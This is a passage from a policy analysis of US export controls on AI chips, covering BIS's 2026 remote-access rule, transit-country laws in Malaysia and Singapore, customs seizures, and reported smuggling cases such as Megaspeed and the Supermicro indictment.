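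Cheng also found no precedent for enforcing such reports between two foreign organisations, but there is now something close to one. The Dutch distributor must report a sale to a US bank's Brazilian subsidiary, and the subsidiary would have to report if it sold the machine to another American-owned company in Brazil. The American parents make this duty easier to defend than one covering sales between a Dutch company and a Brazilian one.

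His warning about allies has proved more accurate. A worldwide reporting requirement would require a German company to tell the US Commerce Department when it sold a server to another German company. The AI Diffusion Rule also applied to friendly countries, and according to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned it amid protests from allies and industry. The legal text for worldwide reporting is much easier to write now than it was in 2024, but there is little sign that political opposition has eased.

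### Objections to BIS's authority

Lawyers who advise companies on export controls doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the November rule. Some of their clients would benefit from a narrower rule, but the doubts have a basis in BIS's own earlier advice. According to Legal 500, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

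BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to this kind of access. The bill has not become law, and it is awkward for BIS to use a power after supporting a bill to grant it. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for all parts of the rule.

BIS also has a reasonable case. The EAR have long restricted shipments according to how the recipient will use the goods, and § 744.24 is written as that kind of restriction on chips. That argument works well for a new shipment to a data centre that serves Chinese companies. It is less convincing for a data centre that received its chips lawfully years ago, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the chips. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule does not specify which prohibition a data centre would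 break by continuing without a licence.

The lawyers also object to how BIS now interprets the 2023 rule. That rule required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says these words always covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to come forward. The National Law Review article treats the interpretation as a retroactive ban on arrangements that had appeared lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

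This gives data centres a reason to withhold information that would help with tracking. An operator that tells BIS who rented its chips in 2024 may be admitting to a violation it did not know it was committing.

The rule could still change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until January 2027. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

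### Cutting off supply

BIS's main power over a foreign company is to cut off its access to American technology. It can add the company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Anyone who wants to export, re-export or transfer EAR-controlled goods to the company then needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *U.S. Bureau Of Industry And Security Amends Export Administration Regulations* (2025).

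BIS can list a foreign company without a conviction or a foreign government's permission. In late November, it listed Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud firm, while the Justice Department was still investigating whether the company had broken export rules, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips but does not retrieve any it has already bought.

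The threat of a listing works best on companies that expect to stay in business. Suppose a distributor expects to earn $20 million from future sales of American chips and could make an extra $1 million by diverting one shipment. If getting caught would end all of those future sales, diversion loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 5 per cent ($1 million divided by $20 million). A shell company set up for a single purchase has no future sales to lose, and its owners can register another company under a new name, so the threat does little to deter it even if BIS is certain to catch it.

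The November rule extends the threat to whole countries. BIS says it will look for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The rule's first large effect came from Nvidia, which can stop shipments without waiting for BIS to punish anyone. In the week after the rule took effect, server makers including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times (report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). The report does not mention Brazil, the other country that now needs licences. Nvidia declined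 to comment.

The halt may be temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said a mechanism existed to eventually release the shipments, but the Financial Times' sources did not know whether they would resume. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out. Aolani, a Singapore company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million.

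Licensing had a quick effect here because the servers had not yet left their manufacturers. But a long halt could delay projects for American users, whom BIS meant to spare. Indian Defense News reports that Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, has announced data centres in Malaysia for OpenAI's operations and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. A halt would also not help locate the servers that had already arrived in the four countries.

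### Where US officials cannot go

To find those servers, somebody has to visit the buildings where they are supposed to be. Under international law, one country's officials may not carry out searches, arrests or seizures in another country without its consent. Even if BIS suspects that the Dutch distributor's stock exists only on paper, its agents cannot force their way into the warehouse, make the manager testify or seize any servers. BIS sends officers to check on buyers abroad, but they need both the host government and the buyer to let them in.

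US authorities have more options if the company has a connection to the United States. A court can order a distributor with an office in California to hand over documents, possibly including records it keeps in the Netherlands. Prosecutors can also charge a foreign manager and wait for him to travel, or ask another government to extradite him. These methods are slow and least useful against a company that has no American staff or property and doesn't plan to buy more chips.

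In 2025, the United States asked the Malaysian government to monitor every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips into the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said Washington wanted to be sure the chips ended up in the data centres they were meant for. US law already prohibited anyone from sending those chips on to China without a licence, but the United States needed Malaysia's help because Malaysian officials had the authority to carry out checks there.

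## What do the transit countries' own laws allow them to do?

Malaysian officers who check a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur airport act under Malaysian law, which does not include the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A transit country can keep a chip registry accurate only as far as its own control list, customs powers and criminal law allow.

### Why a willing government may be unable to act

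Suppose BIS tells a transit country's customs service that the machine with eight H100s is in a warehouse at the main airport and will fly to Shenzhen in the morning. The head of customs wants to help, but her own country's law may not give her grounds to hold the crate.

The H100 may not be on a transit country's control list. Many countries take their lists from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the United States set its AI chip limits unilaterally. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that the international lists lag behind because all Wassenaar members, including Russia, must agree to a new item, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state, so the group can't adopt a rule for China alone.

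Many governments have a *catch-all control*, which lets officials stop an unlisted item because of how the recipient may use it. Among the US allies that CSIS studied, these controls mostly cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. If the buyer in Shenzhen rents computing power to app developers, these controls may not cover the shipment.

Missing legal powers are only part of the explanation. CSIS found that the allies could generally add items to their control lists without waiting for an international group. The Netherlands did so in June 2023 for chipmaking machines, and Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 types of such equipment. CSIS studied no Southeast Asian governments, but its finding suggests that "our law doesn't cover it" may not be a complete answer there either.

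The crate may also be in a *free zone*, an area where traders can land goods, store them and send them on without paying import duty. For duty purposes, goods there have usually not entered the country. If the country's export controls treat them the same way, the head of customs cannot demand an export permit. *Transhipment*, the transfer of goods from one ship or plane to another on the way to their destination, raises the same problem.

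She probably would not have known about the crate without the tip from BIS. Customs services open a small share of shipments and otherwise rely on papers the shipper or its freight forwarder fills in. If the papers list the machine as "computer components", it looks like thousands of other shipments.

Finally, violating the EAR may not be an offence in the transit country. Even if BIS is right that the chips need an American licence, the owner could reasonably ask a local court to release the shipment if nothing else is wrong with it.

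### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

Malaysia has tried to remove several of these obstacles, although its official documents are inconsistent about how far it has gone. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that "all" exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin immediately required a permit. The announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), described the requirement as a way to close gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, Malaysia's control list.

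The legal text is narrower. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) relies on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control. A shipper must give the ministry 30 days' notice if he knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, or taking part in transactions with people who do. A note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, also ties the ministry's power to suspicions about such weapons. A trader who sent H100s to a chatbot company in Shenzhen could therefore argue that he had no duty to notify the ministry.

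The ministry's guidance to companies goes further than the directive. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI tells anyone whose product meets the technical thresholds, or who can't tell whether it does, to submit an assessment form at least 30 days before shipment, even when nobody suspects a link to weapons. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The ministry therefore expects to be told about every such shipment, but a defendant's lawyer would start from the text of the Act rather than the guideline.

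Malaysia's rule uses the same thresholds as the American ones. It covers any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, including the H100, as well as some slower chips and computers that contain any of these chips. According to the guidance, the rule applies in free zones. The guidance's warning signs include buyers that are shell companies and goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination.

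The directive's most useful requirement is that permit applicants attach a re-export licence from the country of origin. A trader who needs a BIS licence and doesn't have one therefore can't complete his Malaysian application. If he ships anyway, Malaysia can pursue him for breaking its own rules, without having to enforce the EAR. The assessment form is less strict, since it lets the applicant tick "No" for re-export authorisation and provide the American licence only "if applicable".

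An individual who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company that does so faces a fine of up to RM20 million, roughly $5 million. The maximum penalties are halved for people and companies that broke the rule unknowingly. RM20 million is less than half the value of either of the large shipments that Malaysian customs seized in 2026, so losing the servers would probably cost a smuggling company more than the fine.

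The form would also give a registry only part of the information needed. It covers the chip model, the quantity, the end user's name and address, the destination and the shipment's tracking number. Like the monthly reports to BIS, it does not include serial numbers.

### Does Malaysia lack a law against re-exports?

The Malaysian government said in a ministry statement of 13 November 2026 that anyone who wanted to export, re-export or transfer AI chips from or through Malaysia had needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act since July 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *PM: Tiada petunjuk cip Nvidia dieksport dari Malaysia*. The statement added that giving customs false information about such goods was a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. Two weeks later, after Gigabyte traced its rack to a Malaysian customer, The Rakyat Post reported the opposite, that the government "admits it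 lacks specific laws to stop physical chip re-exports", but the article quotes no minister saying so. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, later pointed to the same controls as the ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

The confusion may come from a remark that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made on 12 November about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if the company had bought chips for its own data centres. He was talking about an investigation into chips that stay in Malaysia, and his doubt is understandable because Malaysia does not require a permit to import them. His remark does not cover chips that leave the country.

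On the same day, he did express a doubt about re-exports, saying the government was examining whether existing laws could deal with transactions that violate US restrictions, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. That doubt is compatible with having a permit requirement, because Malaysia can punish someone for shipping chips without a Malaysian permit or for lying to customs, but it has not made every breach of the EAR a Malaysian offence.

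The Rakyat Post's claim is therefore wrong as it stands, but Malaysia's law has weak points. The directive took effect on 14 July 2025, so it doesn't cover chips that left before then. AI chips were still not on the control list a year later. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), which records a notification Malaysia made in July 2026, calls them "unlisted" goods. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to June 2025, before the directive. Some chips and servers may be listed for other reasons, such as their encryption functions, since the directive has separate categories for listed goods that meet its thresholds. For the rest, the permit requirement depends on section 12 and its link to weapons. Listing the chips would make cases much simpler to prosecute, because prosecutors would no longer have to show what a trader knew or should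 have suspected about the buyer.

Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia after the directive took effect. Under the present law, if someone then sent it to Shanghai without notifying the ministry, prosecutors could bring a charge under section 12, but the defence could argue that nobody suspected a weapons programme. If the customs papers also misdescribed the rack, prosecutors would have a second charge that didn't depend on the buyer's plans for it.

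### The seizures of June and October 2026

Malaysian customs found false descriptions in both of its large seizures in 2026. On 5 June, officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about RM52.9 million. The papers described the servers as "computer components", and customs believed the servers were bound for another Asian country, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). Customs opened an investigation under section 12.

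On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same free zone, in transit from one Asian country to another. They were worth about RM49.5 million, and the shipping documents listed them as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipment lacked the required permit.

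The average server was worth about RM735,000 in June and RM1.65 million in October. The later machines may have held newer chips or more of them, but customs did not name the models.

The seizures show that Malaysian officers can search a free-zone warehouse and hold what they find, but not how much they miss. Customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate suspected of at least five attempts, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments account for RM102.4 million, so the others were probably small.

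Officers can't rely on labels to decide which shipments to open. At the press conference about the June seizure, the airport's customs director also described a shipment of 4,760 vape cartridges that officers suspected of containing methamphetamine. The sender had hidden them inside computer casings and declared them as computer spare parts, apparently because drug smugglers, too, expect computer parts to attract little attention.

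When customs announced the two seizures, it did not publicly identify who was behind either shipment, though in both cases it had called in a local company that handled the shipment. After the June seizure, the customs director declined to say where the servers had come from, where the chips were made or where the shipment was going, according to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid*. That is normal during an investigation, and customs may have told American officials more in private. The serial numbers of the 102 seized servers would be more useful to a registry than the servers themselves, because each number could be traced to a manufacturer and a first buyer.

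### Chips that come in without a record

Malaysia's directive requires a permit to export AI chips, but not to import them or sell them within the country. An importer can buy a server with eight H100s and sell it to another company in Malaysia without telling the ministry. If that company then exports the server but declares it as spare parts, officials have no earlier record that would make them suspicious.

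Johari told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The lack of records also limits what officials can learn from site visits. An inspector can't tell whether servers are missing without knowing how many arrived. The ministry visits data centres as part of its regular monitoring of the industry. But it insisted that any visits to sites where Speedmatrix rents space had not cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

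Johari said some companies had exploited this by renting space in Malaysian data centres, importing chips, and re-exporting them without using them there. Yet officials struggled to investigate specific companies. On 10 November, he said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. By 13 November, the ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left. On 18 November, Johari said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded chips, and that officials would look for shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

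He was right to want evidence before accusing anyone. But a smuggler would falsify the manifest, and a search for "GPU servers" would have missed both large shipments that customs seized in 2026.

The government is drafting a law that would fill part of the gap. Data-centre operators would have to disclose who they are, where their facilities are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, The Jakarta Post reports. The Digital Ministry is preparing a separate data-centre bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027.

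The electricity figures could help officials decide which sites to visit. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1,000 such servers need about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. If an operator declared that many and its site never drew more than 3 megawatts, officials would have a good reason to visit. Idle servers draw much less, so a low figure would not prove that any were missing.

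Counting imports would still fall short of a registry. An operator that had declared 1,000 H100s could export 200 and replace them with older A100s without changing the total, but checking serial numbers would reveal the swap.

A disclosure law would also have to apply to the right company, since a data centre's operator often doesn't own the servers inside. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Nvidia's private terms are stricter than Malaysian law on this point. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

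In the meantime, Malaysia has directed all data-centre operators that use chips of five nanometres or below to comply with the American rule of November 2026, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, said on 30 November. The government also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. An operator that needs no more American chips might ignore the instruction unless Malaysia penalises operators for doing so.

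### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, but it will prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws, according to Outlook India's account of the Ministry of Home Affairs' position. If a company in Singapore sends a server to China without a BIS licence, it is up to the United States to enforce the licence requirement, though Singapore may prosecute the company if it lied to get the server.

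Its current server cases follow this approach. Police allege that the accused told suppliers such as Dell and Supermicro that companies in Singapore would be the end users. Such deception would be a crime even if the United States had no export controls, so the government can prosecute without taking a position on American policy towards China.

But a fraud case depends on what the supplier asked. A buyer who never had to name an end user may not have lied. If someone at the supplier knew where the servers were really going, the defence can argue that nobody deceived the company. A fraud inquiry also takes time, and a customs officer inspecting a shipment may not yet have evidence of what the buyer told a supplier abroad.

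If a registry required resellers to report to BIS, one in Singapore that ignored the duty would be breaking only a foreign rule. If the registry instead relied on contracts that required resellers to report each resale to their supplier, a false report might count as fraud in Singapore. Failing to report would be harder to prosecute, although the supplier could sue for breach of contract.

Fraud cases also need evidence from the supplier, which is often American. On 12 November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. This is one government's account, and Singapore was under pressure to explain what it had done about Megaspeed. Still, US agencies also have to cooperate if they want foreign police to act. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim,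 said on 13 November that his country had received no formal request about Megaspeed from either Singapore or the United States.

### How other transit countries compare

India's control list, SCOMET, covers certain advanced chips and computers that contain them, according to Outlook India. The entries use performance thresholds, as the American and Malaysian rules do. A listing gives officials a clearer basis for acting than Malaysia's catch-all does, because it specifies which items are controlled. The Indian government has not confirmed any case of AI chip smuggling through the country.

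Taiwan matters because so many chips and servers come from there. CSIS says Taiwan can restrict exports to named end users, though less broadly than the US Entity List does. It also says that no US ally has China-wide controls on advanced semiconductors, with Taiwan a partial exception. Gigabyte said it had obtained an export permit for the rack it sent to Malaysia. The permit was probably Taiwanese, because BIS did not generally require a licence for Malaysian-owned buyers in late 2025.

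In the table, "not established" marks an open question. It does not mean that a country has no such rule.

| Place | Does it control advanced AI chips? | Do its controls cover transit? | Can officials inspect the goods? | Can officials share what they find with the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes, as unlisted goods under a catch-all | Yes, including in free zones | Yes, customs has seized servers in a free zone | The government says it will cooperate; legal limits not established |
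| Singapore | Not established; it does not enforce unilateral US controls | Not established | Police can investigate fraud; powers over goods in transit not established | Not established |
| Taiwan | Probably, judging by Gigabyte's permit | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| India | Yes, above set performance thresholds | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Thailand | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
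| Indonesia | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Vietnam | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Hong Kong | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The column on sharing is the least certain, and a registry depends heavily on sharing. A customs service may find a server and read its serial number but be unable to send the number to BIS if its secrecy rules treat a trader's papers as confidential.

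### Why governments hesitate

If Malaysia made every breach of the EAR a crime, US officials could change Malaysian criminal law by amending an American regulation. Most legislatures, including the US Congress, would not accept that. Sim told Parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would carry out its "own independent review in accordance with Malaysian law", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

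The new American rule would also be a poor basis for a Malaysian prosecution because parts of it are unclear. On 18 November, the day before it took effect, Johari was still asking US authorities for details of its licensing requirements, and he had 117 approved data-centre projects to inform. By the following week, his ministry had not issued an official notice because it was still waiting for clarification. American law firms also disagree about parts of the rule.

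China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with RM541.9 billion of trade, or 17.7 per cent of the total. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States includes an article on alignment with US export controls. Referring to the agreement, opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal asked in Parliament whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China if the United States did. The ministry has said that a neighbouring article, on import restrictions, would require Malaysia to act only on matters of shared concern.

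Beijing has warned other governments against siding with Washington. China's ambassador to the Netherlands said Dutch alignment with American controls "will not be without consequences", according to CSIS. Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing in chip production there, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. Malaysia's permit requirement suits this position because it applies to all destinations and doesn't mention China.

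Data centres are also a large part of Malaysia's economic plans. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investments Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that the American restrictions could cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That case assumes six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

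These figures are a good argument against cutting off Chinese customers who rent computing power in Malaysia, but a much weaker one against stopping re-exports. Even if Malaysia wants to keep those customers, it has its own reasons to stop chips from leaving. A server shipped on to Shenzhen isn't used in a Malaysian data centre, and smuggling has already led the United States to tighten its restrictions on Malaysia.

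Inspection is expensive, though, and most of the benefit goes to the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 crates of computer parts pass through an airport each month and five of them hold smuggled AI servers. If officers open 100 crates at random, they have about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need to open about 3,700. At one hour a crate, that would keep around 23 officers busy full-time, and nearly all the crates they delayed would be lawful. The owners of those crates could move their business to another airport, which is a risk for a government whose free zone competes on speed.

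If import records or a supplier's list narrowed the search to 50 crates that included all five, two officers could open all 50 within a week.

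## Which cases have been hardest to trace, and how many chips are missing?

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud firm, has been the hardest case to trace. Nvidia has counted machines at its sites, and American and Singaporean officials have visited the company, but nobody has publicly accounted for about 50,000 of the chips it imported. Nobody knows how many chips are missing in total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 H100s into China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

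Most of the evidence comes from criminal charges and press reports that no court has tested, and the strongest evidence covers small numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the publicly known cases. One involves a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one defendant was awaiting sentencing and two others still faced charges.

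### Replica servers in the New York case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

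In this case, the intermediary, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme diverted at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI quotes another passage of the indictment, which alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* treats the entire $2.5 billion as smuggled, which goes further than the charges.

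Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then allegedly to China. A registry would have listed Company-1 as the owner, with a serial number for each machine. It would probably also have listed Company-1 as the end user, because prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to that effect. It would not have recorded any shipments to China, because everyone who could have reported them was allegedly part of the scheme.

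The registry could still have given officials reason to be suspicious. The indictment alleges that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the company bought about 80,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that is 10,000 servers, which would draw about 100 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. An official who saw that total under one company's name could have asked which data centre had that much power.

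A visit to the warehouse might not have shown whether the hardware was there. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance team during an August 2025 audit, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. The department did not say in its announcement whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

Random inspections work only if inspectors can tell a real server from a fake one. Suppose half of a buyer's servers are missing. If an inspector checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are there is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But if the missing servers have been replaced with replicas that pass the check, the inspector will find nothing missing, however many machines are checked. To detect the replicas, the inspector would have to switch the servers on and verify each chip's identity electronically,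 or take some away for testing.

The case also weakens the assumption that a registry can rely on the first seller. One defendant was a senior vice president at Supermicro, an American company, and another managed its Taiwan office. Prosecutors allege that they deceived the company's compliance staff, who might therefore have unknowingly sent BIS a false report. Company-1 and those insiders were the main parties who failed to cooperate. The charges describe no role for any foreign government, although inspectors would have needed one's permission to enter.

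### Earthmade Computer and the email to Malaysia

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the California-based owner of Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, including to the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. They allege that he and others gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not need a US licence at the time. Freight companies then allegedly took the servers on to China.

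The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 a server. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 a chip, which matches the price Grunewald and Aird assumed in 2023. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

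If that is true, someone in the Malaysian government had the information a registry needs. It is unclear why the co-conspirator told the official, or whether the official told anyone else. Malaysia did not yet require a permit to export AI chips, so the official may have seen no reason to act. A registry would have listed 27 servers in Kuala Lumpur unless Malaysia had agreed to share such information.

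BIS could have checked much of this without Malaysia's help, because Earthmade was in California and had bought the servers from an American company. Prosecutors say two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. If the registry had listed Malaysian data centres as the end users, an auditor with Earthmade's bank records could have asked why shipping companies were paying for the data centres' servers. Earthmade and the freight companies were the most obviously unwilling to cooperate. Malaysia's help would have mattered most after the servers arrived.

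### Singapore's fraud cases and the 917 servers

Singapore's prosecutors have to prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, but not where the servers ended up. Their first charges came in early 2025, after an anonymous tip-off. Police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Two allegedly conspired in 2024 to falsely tell a supplier that they would not resell equipment to unauthorised parties. The third allegedly named a Singapore company as the recipient of equipment meant for someone else. PC Gamer's *Group allegedly trying to smuggle Nvidia Blackwell chips stare down bail*, citing Reuters, put the transactions at $390 million.

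K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said at the time that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that officials did not know whether they had stayed there. He also said Singapore had asked the United States whether the machines contained controlled items, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI servers used in Singapore allegedly using banned AI GPUs smuggled*. If the police had the serial numbers from invoices, they could have used a registry to answer that question quickly.

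A registry would have listed a Singapore company as the end user, as the suppliers believed, so it would not have shown where the servers were. Singapore's police could question that company, but they would have needed Malaysian officials to find the machines in Malaysia. They also needed American officials to share what they knew, and Singapore later complained that it had received little help in a related investigation.

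In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers smuggled, but the article says only that they may contain Nvidia chips. The case would involve at most 7,336 chips if none of the servers held more than eight, and a fraud conviction would not show that any of the chips reached China. By Outlook India's count in *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, police had charged four people and four companies in the server cases. Taiwan's prosecutors addressed exports more directly in September 2026, when they indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware.

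Singapore attracted suspicion partly because it had become Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue by location in 2024. Nvidia replied that customers send their invoices through Singapore and that goods shipped there made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025. The revenue figure is therefore a poor measure of smuggling, but 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year, which was about $130 billion, would still be $2.6 billion, more than six times the value of the transactions in the first fraud case. A registry would need to record delivery addresses, because billing addresses would place many chips in Singapore that had never been there.

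### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs and worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's machines across several sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 fewer than the import figure.

This is roughly what a registry with inspections would involve. Trade records showed how many chips Megaspeed should have had, and a physical count showed how many were at its sites. The missing chips could have been in storage, on the way to a new data centre, at a site Nvidia had not visited, with another lawful user or in China. A registry would also have given the serial number of each missing chip. Officials could then have compared those with serial numbers from seized servers, or from loan documents like those for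 the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In November 2026, the company announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit could resolve much of the uncertainty, but only if outsiders can test the chips, given what prosecutors say happened in the New York case.

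The technology news site The Information reported a much larger case, in which a network of companies in China and Singapore allegedly helped move around 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. According to Outlook India, the report linked the network to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and Reuters said it could not verify the allegations.

Even if all 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed is known to have imported had gone to China, other companies would have had to supply at least 104,000 of The Information's 240,000 chips. The Information's figure covers Hopper and older chips, while Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 are newer B200s. The 240,000 and 50,000 figures therefore probably describe mostly different chips, and the larger should not be read as an update of the smaller.

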